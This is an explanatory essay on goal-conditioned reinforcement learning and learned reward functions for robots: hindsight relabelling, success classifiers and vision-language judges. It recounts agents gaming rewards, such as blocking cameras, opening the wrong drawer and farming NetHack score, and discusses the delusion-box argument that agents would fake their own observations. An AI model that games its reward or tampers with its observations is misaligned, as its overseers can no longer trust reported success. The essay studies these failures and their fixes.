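In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives both the current state and a goal, so one network learns to reach many goals. The training program draws a goal at the start of each attempt. The goal can be a complete state or only part of one. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a yes-or-no condition on states, such as having a particular horizontal position. "Any empty slot" would fit this format, but someone would have to write a program to check it, and examples were supposed to make that work unnecessary.

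Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for a goal state $g$ as the scaled probability of being there at the next step:

$$r_g(s_t, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\, p(s_{t+1} = g \mid s_t, a_t)$$

They prove that the discounted sum of this reward equals the probability of $g$ under the policy's occupancy measure. The agent therefore maximises the share of its discounted time spent in the goal state. For continuous quantities such as joint angles, the probability becomes a probability density. In the toy boat race with Dock as the goal, racing scores 0.81 and circling scores 0. Eysenbach and colleagues find the reward appealing because nobody has to choose a distance, whereas Singh and colleagues chose one for their baseline.

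A goal state amounts to a reward, just as a set of success examples does. But when $g$ is the only example, maximising and matching rank policies in the same order, because the Hellinger score for matching becomes $\sqrt{\mu_\pi(g)}$, which increases with the time spent in $g$. The agent cannot concentrate on the worst of several examples, but it also has no others to learn from if this one is misleading.

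### Learning from failed attempts

As in the brick-stacking task, random movement rarely reaches a specific goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a string of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string equals a target. A 40-bit string has about a trillion possible values, so an ordinary agent would almost never receive anything but −1. The standard algorithm they tried solved the task only up to 13 bits.

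Their solution, *hindsight relabelling*, reuses failed attempts as successful attempts at other goals. Suppose the string has four bits, the agent starts at 0000 and the goal is 0011. The agent has two steps and gets the first one wrong:

| Step | State | Action | New state | Reward for goal 0011 | Reward for goal 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | Flip bit 2 | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0100 | Flip bit 4 | 0101 | −1 | 0 |

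The attempt failed, but it reached 0101. The training program therefore stores the same two steps a second time with 0101 as the goal, and the second step now earns the best possible reward. The agent can learn from this step that flipping the fourth bit is right when only that bit differs from the goal. Bootstrapping then passes some of this value back to the first step. After many such attempts, the network can generalise to goals it has never reached. With this relabelling, the same algorithm solved the task for up to 50 bits.

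This works because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen for another purpose, which researchers call *off-policy* learning. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on the technique, writes the available substitute goals at step $t$ of an attempt with $T$ steps as

$$\mathcal{G}_t = \{\, m(s_{t'}) : t \le t' \le T \,\}$$

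where $m$ converts a state into the goal that it achieves. Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results by drawing four or eight substitute goals per step from later in the same attempt.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the standard algorithm solved none of the tasks, and with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. When the team tried several rewards based on the distance between the object and its target in place of the yes-or-no reward, the agents failed at every task, with or without relabelling. Some learned not to touch the box at all, probably because pushing it in the wrong direction lost reward.

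In this fairly direct comparison, rewarding the outcome did much better than rewarding progress towards it. But the yes-or-no check was itself a hand-written scalar reward, which the program computed from the object's position in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't compare examples with scalar rewards.

Choosing the function $m$ also means assuming which features of a state matter. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two requirements of hindsight relabelling: every goal has a binary reward, and a known function gives the unique goal each state achieves. It also investigates settings where these requirements don't hold. If $m$ recorded only the position of the cloth-draping robot's gripper, the program would relabel every failed attempt as a success at reaching some gripper position. The robot would learn faster, but the cloth would still have no effect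 on its training.

### Learning which states are reachable

The method of Eysenbach and colleagues does not need a hand-written check. The training program takes a state and action from the agent's experience and pairs them with a state from later in the same attempt, with nearer steps more likely to come up. It also pairs them with a later state drawn at random from all the data. A network called the *critic* learns to tell genuine futures from random ones, an approach known as *contrastive learning*. The critic converts the state and action into one list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, converts the possible future state into another, $\psi(g)$, and outputs their inner product. If it learns perfectly, its output is

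$$f^*(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a genuine future state is $g$ and $p(g)$ is the probability that a random one is.

Suppose the goal makes up 1 percent of random future states, but 5 percent of the states that follow one action and 2 percent of the states that follow another. The critic outputs $\log 5$ for the first action and $\log 2$ for the second, so the policy learns to choose the first. The 1 percent is $p(g)$, which is the same for both actions and so does not affect the choice. The critic ranks actions by how likely they are to lead to the goal, and nobody has to label any state as a success.

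In practice, the data come from attempts at many goals, so the critic estimates how often a state follows an action when the agent may have been pursuing a different goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that training approximately improves the policy in a tabular setting with a perfect critic, but the proof requires the program to discard attempts that the agent would have made very differently if it had been aiming for the state it reached. They left this step out of their main experiments because it sometimes hurt performance. A guarantee about the best possible policy therefore doesn't automatically apply to the agents they trained.

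Contrastive agents did better than earlier methods on most of the team's tasks. On the hardest image-based task, moving an object from one bin to another, they succeeded less than half the time, but the other methods made no progress.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, scaled up this approach by deepening the networks from the usual 4 layers to 64 in ten simulated tasks, and to as many as 1,024 in mazes. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to reach a target and stay close to it. Its average time near the target rose from about 13 steps in 1,000 to 649. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of improving smoothly.

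Deeper networks did not always perform better. When agents learned from a fixed dataset, performance fell sharply between 4 and 64 layers in two of the three environments tested. A deep network also learned poorly from data that a shallow one had collected online, because the shallow agent had explored too little. Relabelling lets an agent learn from whatever states it reaches, so the agent still needs to explore enough to reach useful ones.

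### Which hacks disappear

Dharna and colleagues give another example of agents exploiting intermediate rewards, from the game NetHack. The aim is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also counts killed monsters and collected gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. An agent trained only to reach a goal state gets no reward for doing this. Hindsight relabelling lets it learn early in training while still rewarding it only for reaching goals.

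The objective also has an upper limit, at least when there are finitely many states, because an agent cannot spend more than all of its time at the goal. But a limit alone does not prevent the exploit, since the return in the toy race was also bounded and the agent still circled. The goal-conditioned objective removes the exploit by giving zero reward in every state other than the goal.

A scalar reward can avoid such exploits too, if its bonuses take the safe form of reward shaping. As *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that a designer can add bonuses of the form

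$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policy is optimal. Here $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of progress. When we add up the discounted bonuses over an endless run, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is bounded, the total depends only on where the agent started, so no route collects more than another. A designer who can write a correct reward for the outcome can then add hints without creating something like the lagoon. Having no intermediate bonuses is therefore an advantage over badly chosen bonuses, which are common, but not over scalar rewards in general.

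### What a goal can leave out

The cloth-draping baseline shows what happens when the goal omits a feature that matters. Goals in real goal-conditioned systems also omit such features, though usually with less serious results. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments, the goal specified only the object's position, within a tolerance, and the arm learned to move a box by both pushing and rolling it. Rolling hardly matters for a box, but a cup of coffee could meet the same kind of goal while lying on its side.

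In one maze used by Eysenbach and colleagues, the state of a simulated four-legged robot had 111 dimensions, but the goal specified only its horizontal position. Their contrastive method performed worse than a simpler one, and they suggest that the short goal description made the task easy for the simpler method. Shorter goal descriptions can be easier to learn from, which gives designers a practical reason to leave features out.

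Even with a complete goal image, this problem remains if the agent's measure of similarity gives too little weight to the important part. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reducing the number of pixels that differ from the goal image. The real-world images used by Singh and colleagues measured 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in total. In a hypothetical image of that size, a small screw might cover 9 pixels, about 0.13 percent, while a slight misplacement of the arm might change 100. The robot would then earn about 11 times as much reward for lining up its arm as for inserting the screw.

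The objective of Eysenbach and colleagues avoids this problem in principle, because an image without the screw is a different state, but a trained critic only approximates that objective. Wang and colleagues found a related error in a maze where a four-legged robot had to move away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high values to positions near the start because they were close to the goal in a straight line, despite the wall. The 64-layer critic learned the maze's layout, and its agent spent 286 of 1,000 steps near the goal, compared with 11 for the 4-layer agent. A learned measure can therefore fail to account for a decisive object, much as a hand-written distance does. The 4-layer agent also scored badly on the actual goal, so this was a failure to learn the task rather than a successful hack.

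The critic's encoding can also make different states indistinguishable. Suppose $\psi$ gives the same list of numbers to the real goal $g$ and to a lookalike $h$, such as a tight screw and a loose one. The critic must then give both the same output, and the best it can do is

$$f(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a) + p(h \mid s,a)}{p(g) + p(h)}$$

If one action can lead only to the tight screw, with probability 0.05, and another only to the loose one, with probability 0.40, the policy will prefer the second action. The agent values both states equally, so it goes for whichever is easier to reach.

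Wang and colleagues saw a possible cause of this problem in a 4-layer network, which gave very similar encodings to the states near the goal along a successful attempt by the humanoid. A 64-layer network spread those states out. The researchers present this as a difference in how well the networks represent the task and do not connect it to an exploit.

The critic is updated during training, so further training can correct some of its mistakes. But this requires detecting that the state the agent reached was not the goal. If the goal description omits the difference between the two states, or the encoding hides it, new experience will seem to confirm the mistake.

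Even a complete and perfectly recognised goal does not specify how the agent should reach it. Ablett and colleagues saw this when their agents, trained with success examples, threw the hammer. Wang and colleagues report a more ambiguous case, in which a humanoid had to get past a wall to reach its target. Some agents with 256-layer networks folded forward and launched themselves over the wall, while others sat on it and wormed their way across. Wang and colleagues describe these as new skills, but if a designer had wanted the humanoid to walk around obstacles, the same behaviour would count as specification gaming.

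Some side effects appear in the final state. Comparing the room with a goal photograph of it tidy would reveal a vase that the robot had broken in front of the camera, but not clutter hidden in the wrong cupboard. Dharna and colleagues use the cupboard example for a robot rewarded for reducing visible mess. A written reward can subtract points for rough contact or wasted energy along the way, but a goal state can't penalize these unless the damage is still visible at the end. In this respect, showing the agent a goal gives the designer less control than writing a reward.

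### When the agent can change what it observes

So far, the agent has had to change the world to make it look like the goal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau use a thought experiment to ask what happens if the agent can change its observations instead. They place a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the environment. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. Their idealised agents are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment consistent with its experience and would need unlimited computing power.

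A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent expects without using it. The agent will therefore use the box once $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. This threshold is about 67 percent if $\bar r$ is 0.5.

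A goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 when it achieves its goal, which it can do only once, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the box can produce observations that satisfy the goal in $n$ steps, while achieving the goal honestly takes $l$ steps. Using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-n}$ and acting honestly is worth at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent will use the box at the latest when

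$$P > 2^{\,n-l}$$

If faking the goal takes 1 step and achieving it takes 11, a probability of about 0.1 percent is enough. A distant goal therefore makes cheating attractive even if the agent thinks a delusion box is unlikely. Ring and Orseau conclude that both agents will use the box. The two thresholds do not prove that the goal-seeking agent turns to it more readily, because each is only an upper limit and the agents discount the future differently.

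The goal-seeking agent is also worse off because it has to replace its observations, so it no longer receives accurate information about the world. The reward-seeking agent can replace only its reward and still observe everything else accurately. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since made-up observations would teach it nothing.

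Ring and Orseau are less definite about the case where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. They argue that the reward-seeking agent behaves like an agent that only tries to survive, because it must stay intact to keep receiving its false reward. The goal-seeking agent might find somewhere safe and then use the box, or it might pursue its real goal, depending on the goal and how dangerous it is to pursue. They present most of these claims as arguments rather than theorems.

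The argument about the goal-seeking agent assumes that the goal is a function "based on the observations only". *Delusion box*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, likewise describes the reward-seeking agent's utility as depending only on its inputs. If the goal instead concerned the actual state of the world, false observations would not achieve it.

Real goal-conditioned systems differ in whether an agent could gain reward by altering its own observations. Andrychowicz and colleagues computed the reward from the box's true position in the simulator, so an agent that did this would have gained nothing. When they moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, a separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. Errors in those estimates made the policy fail in three of the first five trials, but the policy could not learn to exploit them because it had already finished training.

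The image-based agents of Eysenbach and colleagues fit the premise much better, because their goals and observations are both images. If such a robot held a printed photograph of the goal in front of its camera, the training program would record that it had reached the goal. The critic would then learn that picking up the photograph leads to the goal, and retraining it on further attempts would strengthen the error. Unlike the idealised agents, this robot would first have to discover the trick by trial and error.

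The robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object similarly looked successful in the image without having done the task. According to Dharna and colleagues, its developers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the human evaluators judge depth. The cues made it harder to mislead the evaluators in that way, but their judgement still depended on what the camera showed.

Another possible solution is to define the goal on the agent's model of the world. Hibbard set out this approach in a 2012 paper, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends it as the natural way to avoid *wireheading*, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing its task. An agent that correctly models the delusion box, a device that lets it alter its own observations, predicts that using the box would leave the outside world unchanged.

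One objection is that the agent's model has to be accurate. An agent with a very inaccurate model would probably have simpler and more serious problems anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, but small errors could still matter. A robot whose model represents a slightly crumpled cloth as a draped one would stop with the cloth still crumpled, without having tampered with anything.

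## Judging success with a classifier: robots trained from photographs of finished tasks

The robots that did drape the cloth learned from 80 images of a finished drape, which a classifier turned into a reward. In the simplest version of this method, the designer collects images of finished and unfinished tasks and trains a neural network to estimate the probability $p_g(y=1 \mid s)$ that an image $s$ shows success. The designer then freezes the network, and the robot practises with the reward

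$$r(s) = \log p_g(y=1 \mid s)$$

The logarithm makes learning easier because it often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal. It also strongly rewards reaching states to which the classifier assigns only a middling probability of success. A probability of 0.001 gives a reward of about −6.9 per step, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.7 and certainty gives 0. A robot that moves from the first state to the second gains 90 percent of the possible increase in per-step reward, even if the second state has nothing to do with the task.

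### Why the policy drifts towards mistakes

A classifier can be accurate on a test set and still be a bad reward, because training the policy changes which images the classifier scores. Singh and colleagues explain that the robot can reach states whose images are unlike any in the classifier's training data, where its output may be wrong.

Suppose the classifier mistakenly gives high scores to one in a thousand unfamiliar images. This error would hardly show in a random sample. But a robot that practises for 25,000 steps, as the cloth-draping robot did, could come across about 25 of these images. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions that led to them more frequent, so the robot sees more and more of them, even though the classifier is no worse than before.

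How far a robot can exploit the classifier depends on the examples of failure in the training data. According to Singh and colleagues, the designer can rule out exploitation only by supplying examples of failure that cover the entire state space. That is about as hard as anticipating every loophole in a written reward.

### Using the robot's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced a method called VICE that collects the failures automatically. The user supplies only success examples, and training repeats a short loop:

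1. The robot acts with its current policy, and the program records the states it visits.
2. The program trains the classifier to tell the success examples from these recorded states.
3. The program updates the policy, using the classifier's current output as the reward.

Suppose a robot arm finds that covering the goal with its gripper earns a high score. Images of the covered goal then appear among the classifier's examples of failure and never among its examples of success, so retraining lowers their score, whereas a classifier that isn't retrained would keep rewarding the arm for covering the goal.

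The classifier in VICE has a particular form, which keeps its output usable as a reward:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = \log D - \log(1-D) = \log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is what the network learns and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The last term rewards the robot for varying its actions. Fu and colleagues describe the aim as imitation, with the policy producing states that match the user's examples, so in theory VICE has a matching objective. However, they acknowledge in an appendix that the formula accounts for how the policy chooses actions but not for how often it visits each state, so the failures VICE learns from are a biased sample.

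They tested VICE in three simulations. A four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away (500 success examples), a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target (10,000), and a point had to find its way through a small maze (1,000). The frozen classifier's failure examples came from a policy that moved at random. They also compared these methods with training on a true binary reward, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

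| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Maze | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |

These figures are for what Fu and colleagues call the ALL query, which asks for success at every step and so adds up the log-probabilities. Their ANY query asks for success at least once, which has probability

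$$1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the classifier's output at step $t$. They recommend choosing the query that fits the designer's intention, partly to reduce reward hacking. For a task like reaching a goal, ANY fits better. But the formula treats repeated looks at the same doubtful image as independent chances. A robot that waits for 20 steps in a state with a score of 0.1 reaches a combined probability of 88 percent, which is more than it would get from one finished state with a score of 0.8. In the experiments, VICE did about equally well with either query. The ant with the frozen classifier did worse with ANY and ended 3.93 from the goal on average, farther away than it had started.

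### Exploitation or poor exploration

The frozen classifier did worst on every task, and Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit a classifier just as it can exploit a reward that a person wrote. But these results don't establish that the agents hacked the classifier, because an agent can also end far from the goal if it never found anything worth pursuing. When an agent hacks the classifier, the learned reward rises while true success stays low, whereas both stay low when it explores poorly. Final distances don't distinguish the two, since an ant that ends up farther from the goal than it started might be heading for a false positive or merely wandering.

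Results with the true binary reward show how much exploration matters here. This reward has no false positives, because being in the goal region is the task. Agents trained on it still ended 1.61 from the goal on Ant and 0.17 on Pusher, presumably because they seldom reached the region and so had little to learn from. VICE did better on both tasks, which shows that its reward was easier to learn from, but not that it reduced hacking, since the true reward could not be hacked. Fu and colleagues credit VICE's advantage to reward shaping. In the maze, where exploration was easier, the true reward did best.

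If easier learning explains why VICE beat the true reward, it may also explain part of its advantage over the frozen classifier.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

VICE needed millions of practice steps and often tens of thousands of success images, which is too much for a physical robot. Singh and colleagues reduced both by reusing old experience and asking a person for labels during training. At fixed intervals, their program shows the person the highest-scoring state since the last query, and the person labels whether it shows success. They call the combined method VICE-RAQ, where RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries.

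Singh and colleagues found that asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, which is the more usual choice, did not work very well. Suppose a book lying flat on top of a shelf scores 0.98 and an odd arm position scores 0.5. The robot will head for the first state, and if the person labels it a failure, the exploit loses its reward. Labeling the second state would improve the classifier somewhere the robot has little reason to go. Only high-scoring states can be false positives, and the policy is already searching for such states, so the robot's own practice uncovers the mistakes the person needs to correct.

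The queries serve a different purpose when the program combines them with VICE. The program adds an image to the success examples if the person answers "success", and does nothing if the person answers "failure", since VICE already treats every visited state as a failure. The queries therefore supply more varied examples of success, and retraining has to remove the false positives.

The team tested four methods on a real robot arm, using 80 success examples per task. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth or put a book on a shelf. The team measured each success rate over ten trials.

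| Task | Queries | Frozen classifier | VICE | Queries alone | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bookshelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combined method's advantage over the frozen classifier is too large to be due to chance, even with only ten trials. The results in the middle columns are less certain, because six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The trials also test fully trained policies, so they don't measure differences between training runs, which were large in simulation for both VICE and queries alone.

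Singh and colleagues attribute the frozen classifier's failures to exploitation. Their own simulations, which also tested a true sparse reward, give some reason to doubt this. On a door-opening task, only one run succeeded across the frozen classifier and the true reward combined. On a task of picking up a ball, both failed in most runs. The true reward cannot have failed because of false positives, so a frozen classifier could fail just as often without any hacking.

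The team also smoothed the classifier by training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. This greatly improved performance on the door and ball tasks but slightly hurt it on pushing. The gains on the door and ball tasks again suggest that much of the difficulty was in finding the goal.

### When every visited state counts as a failure

Retraining also has a drawback, because VICE counts every state the robot visits as a failure, including promising states on the way to the goal. Gupta, Li and Levine (2021), in *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions*, describe the effect in a zigzag maze. A flexible classifier can easily give every visited state a probability of success near zero, so the agent has nothing to indicate which way to go. Smoothing the classifier gives high scores to states just across a wall from the goal, because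 they are close to it in a straight line, and the agent gets stuck there.

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that VICE got stuck in this way. This resembles reward hacking, since the agent settles where the learned reward is misleadingly high. The researchers expect retraining to correct the reward eventually, but until then the agent learns from the misleading version.

Their remedy is a classifier that stays uncertain about states it has rarely seen. To score a state, the method asks how well a classifier could fit the data if that state carried the label "success", and then how well if it carried the label "failure". It compares the two fits. Suppose a table stores each state separately, and a state appears $G$ times among the success examples and $N$ times in the agent's experience. Adding one success label gives a fitted success probability of $(G+1)/(N+G+1)$. Adding one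 failure label gives a fitted failure probability of $(N+1)/(N+G+1)$. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the reward:

$$r(s) = \frac{G+1}{N+G+2}$$

A state missing from the success examples has a reward of $1/(N+2)$ after $N$ visits, which is 0.5 before the agent's first visit, 0.083 after ten and about 0.001 after a thousand. The reward of a state with five success examples also falls, but after a thousand visits it is still six times that of a state with none. With a neural network in place of the table, similar states share information, so the reward also guides the agent towards the examples.

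This reward is relatively high in unfamiliar states, where a frozen classifier is easiest to exploit. It works only because each visit to a state lowers the reward there. If a designer froze the reward, an agent could find an unfamiliar state early on and collect 0.5 per step there indefinitely.

MURAL did better than VICE on two mazes and on simulated tasks with a robot arm, a robot hand and a four-legged robot. These results mainly concern exploration and provide little evidence of how often either method's classifier gave high scores to unfinished tasks.

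The robot's visited states also include real successes once it improves, and treating those as failures teaches the classifier the wrong lesson. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, instead treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture and let $\ell_0(s) = -\log(1 - D(s))$ be the penalty for giving a failed state a high score. The penalty on failures then follows from data that the program already has:

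$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}[\ell_0] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\ell_0] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}[\ell_0]$$

Suppose a quarter of the agent's states are successes. If the penalty averages 1.0 over all of the agent's states and 2.5 over the success examples, the right-hand side is $1.0 - 0.25 \times 2.5 = 0.375$. The failures therefore have an average penalty of $0.375/0.75 = 0.5$. Training can reduce this figure without penalising the classifier for high scores on real successes. A neural network can sometimes make the estimate negative by memorising its data, so Xu and Denil add a limit to prevent that.

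The weak point is $\eta$, whose true value is unknown and should rise as the agent improves. Xu and Denil fixed it at 0.5, which worked best on an object-lifting task. Lower values made the classifier label everything a failure, and higher values made it label everything a success, which would bring back the false positives. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout.

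### Exploits seen directly

Xu and Denil also recorded what agents do when they train against a frozen learned reward. They trained the reward network on camera images with known reward values, taken from policies at every stage of training. This data, which included many failures, gave the network more information than success examples alone would.

The agents still found its errors. A simulated two-legged walker held a pose that looked like walking but did not move. An arm meant to lift an object dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. In each case the predicted reward stayed high although the agent was not doing the task, so these failures are clearly reward hacking rather than poor exploration.

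A common safeguard is to use the lowest prediction from several reward networks. This helped the walker at first, but its performance later collapsed because none of the networks was reliable in the states the walker had reached.

Adding a second classifier, which estimates whether a state resembles the reward network's training data, did work. The agent receives the predicted reward only when this classifier's output is above 0.5, and otherwise receives 0. The program keeps updating the classifier on the agent's latest states, using the unlabelled-mixture method. On the lifting task, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with the true reward. Updating the classifier prevented the exploits even when it treated all the agent's states as unreliable, but that version suppressed too much reward, and performance declined after some early progress.

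### Vision-language models as judges

Many robotics researchers now use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, instead of training a new classifier for each task. The model receives a video of the robot and an instruction such as "put the lid on the pot", and estimates whether the robot has succeeded. The designer needs no photographs of the finished task, because the model has already learned from a very large number of images.

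Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, compared predicted reward with true success, a comparison missing from the VICE results. They trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using rewards from a frozen copy of the model Qwen3-VL-8B. The predicted reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero. On another task, placing a can, the model labeled 26.1 percent of video clips of the unfinished task as successful, often as soon as the robot had picked up the can.

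The team reduced these errors with examples. They took three demonstrations, cut them into clips that stopped at every possible moment, and had a second model rewrite the instruction until the first model judged the clips better. The search maximised

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

For the can task, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1 percent to zero, but true positives fell from 100 to 68.8 percent. The new instruction still scores higher under the formula, at 1.007 compared with 0.749 for the original, but a judge that never reports success scores 1.000. The team ran the search ten times to avoid ending up with such a judge.

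These error rates come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, and the demonstrations contain no failed attempts, only unfinished ones. Still, the improvement carried over to training. After about 100 attempts by a physical robot at putting a lid on a pot, success was 20 percent higher than with the original instruction and about as high as with a success check the team had written by hand.

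*VLAW* (2026) found that a smaller model of the same family was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no. Its simpler fix was to count an attempt as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives among 40 hand-labelled attempts. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how such models can score the same robot behaviour differently when someone paraphrases the instruction.

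Other teams trained reward models specifically for robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots, which people had checked and scored from 1 to 5 for progress. The team's own model, RoboReward 8B, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.665 points. Lee and colleagues then trained a robot arm with different sources of reward. The arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 75 percent of 20 trials after training with human rewards, 50 percent with RoboReward 8B and 10 percent with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, up from 5 percent before training. It opened a drawer in 90, 80 and 45 percent of trials, respectively, up from 10 percent before training.

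Training needed examples of failure, but most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so the team made artificial failures by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions or by cutting the videos short. Without these, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.845 to 1.450, even though its training data still included some real failures.

### Opening the wrong drawer

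In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of robots trained with it. But *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a designer can't trust a frozen judge just because it was accurate when checked in advance.

They mainly studied Robometer, a reward model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained on over a million robot and human recordings. The training data include failed attempts, successful videos with mismatched instructions, and videos played backwards so that the robot seems to undo its work. Because its training covered these failures, Robometer might have seemed the frozen judge most likely to be safe.

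The task was to open the middle of several drawers. Luo and colleagues started from a partly trained policy that opened the correct drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts and a wrong one in 14.1 percent. They then trained copies of it with different rewards but the same learning algorithm and amount of practice. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
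|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row rules out the explanation that complicated the earlier experiments, because with a correct reward the policy explored well enough to improve and did not learn to open the wrong drawer. The difference therefore comes from the learned rewards. The same difference appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0 percent after training with true completion.

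A designer watching the success rate would have seen it rise, as Lee and colleagues did. Robometer's accuracy would also have looked good, because when it compares a random successful attempt with a random failed one, it scores the success higher 85 percent of the time. But in most failed attempts the robot achieves little, which makes them easy to recognise. Robometer can detect that a drawer has opened but not whether it is the one the robot was told to open, so when the robot opened the wrong drawer in the failed attempt, the figure drops to 54 percent, barely better than chance.

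A short calculation explains why the mistake grows. Luo and colleagues consider training that maximises reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point. The best policy then reweights the starting policy's attempts $\tau$ by their rewards:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the average of all attempts. At the start, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for the correct drawer, 0.61 for the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall. Both drawer outcomes score far above 0.32, so both become more frequent, while attempts that open nothing become rarer. Training can therefore reinforce the exploit even when the judge scores it below success, because the robot's ordinary failures bring the average down.

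The same reasoning predicted the results of a second task in advance. A robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. Robometer scored the decoy higher on average in only one of three arrangements, at 0.67 against 0.55 for the red cube. Training raised decoy stacks from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Testing a flawed judge in one layout can therefore miss serious hacking that it would cause in another.

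This suggests a check that designers can run before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and see whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. But someone has to think of the relevant kind of failure, and a policy may later learn one that never occurred in those attempts.

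Training more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures, so Luo and colleagues changed the reward, using a method that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction does not mention to its original place, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this reward, correct openings rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. On the physical robot, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the original Robometer reward.

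## Imitating an expert's behaviour: agents that loop instead of finishing, and discriminators that learn irrelevant details

Robometer kept rewarding the wrong drawer because it wasn't updated during training. Adversarial imitation, by contrast, keeps retraining its discriminator. Its training loop is much like VICE's, but it learns from demonstrations instead of success examples. The best-known version, usually called GAIL, comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

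### The alternating training

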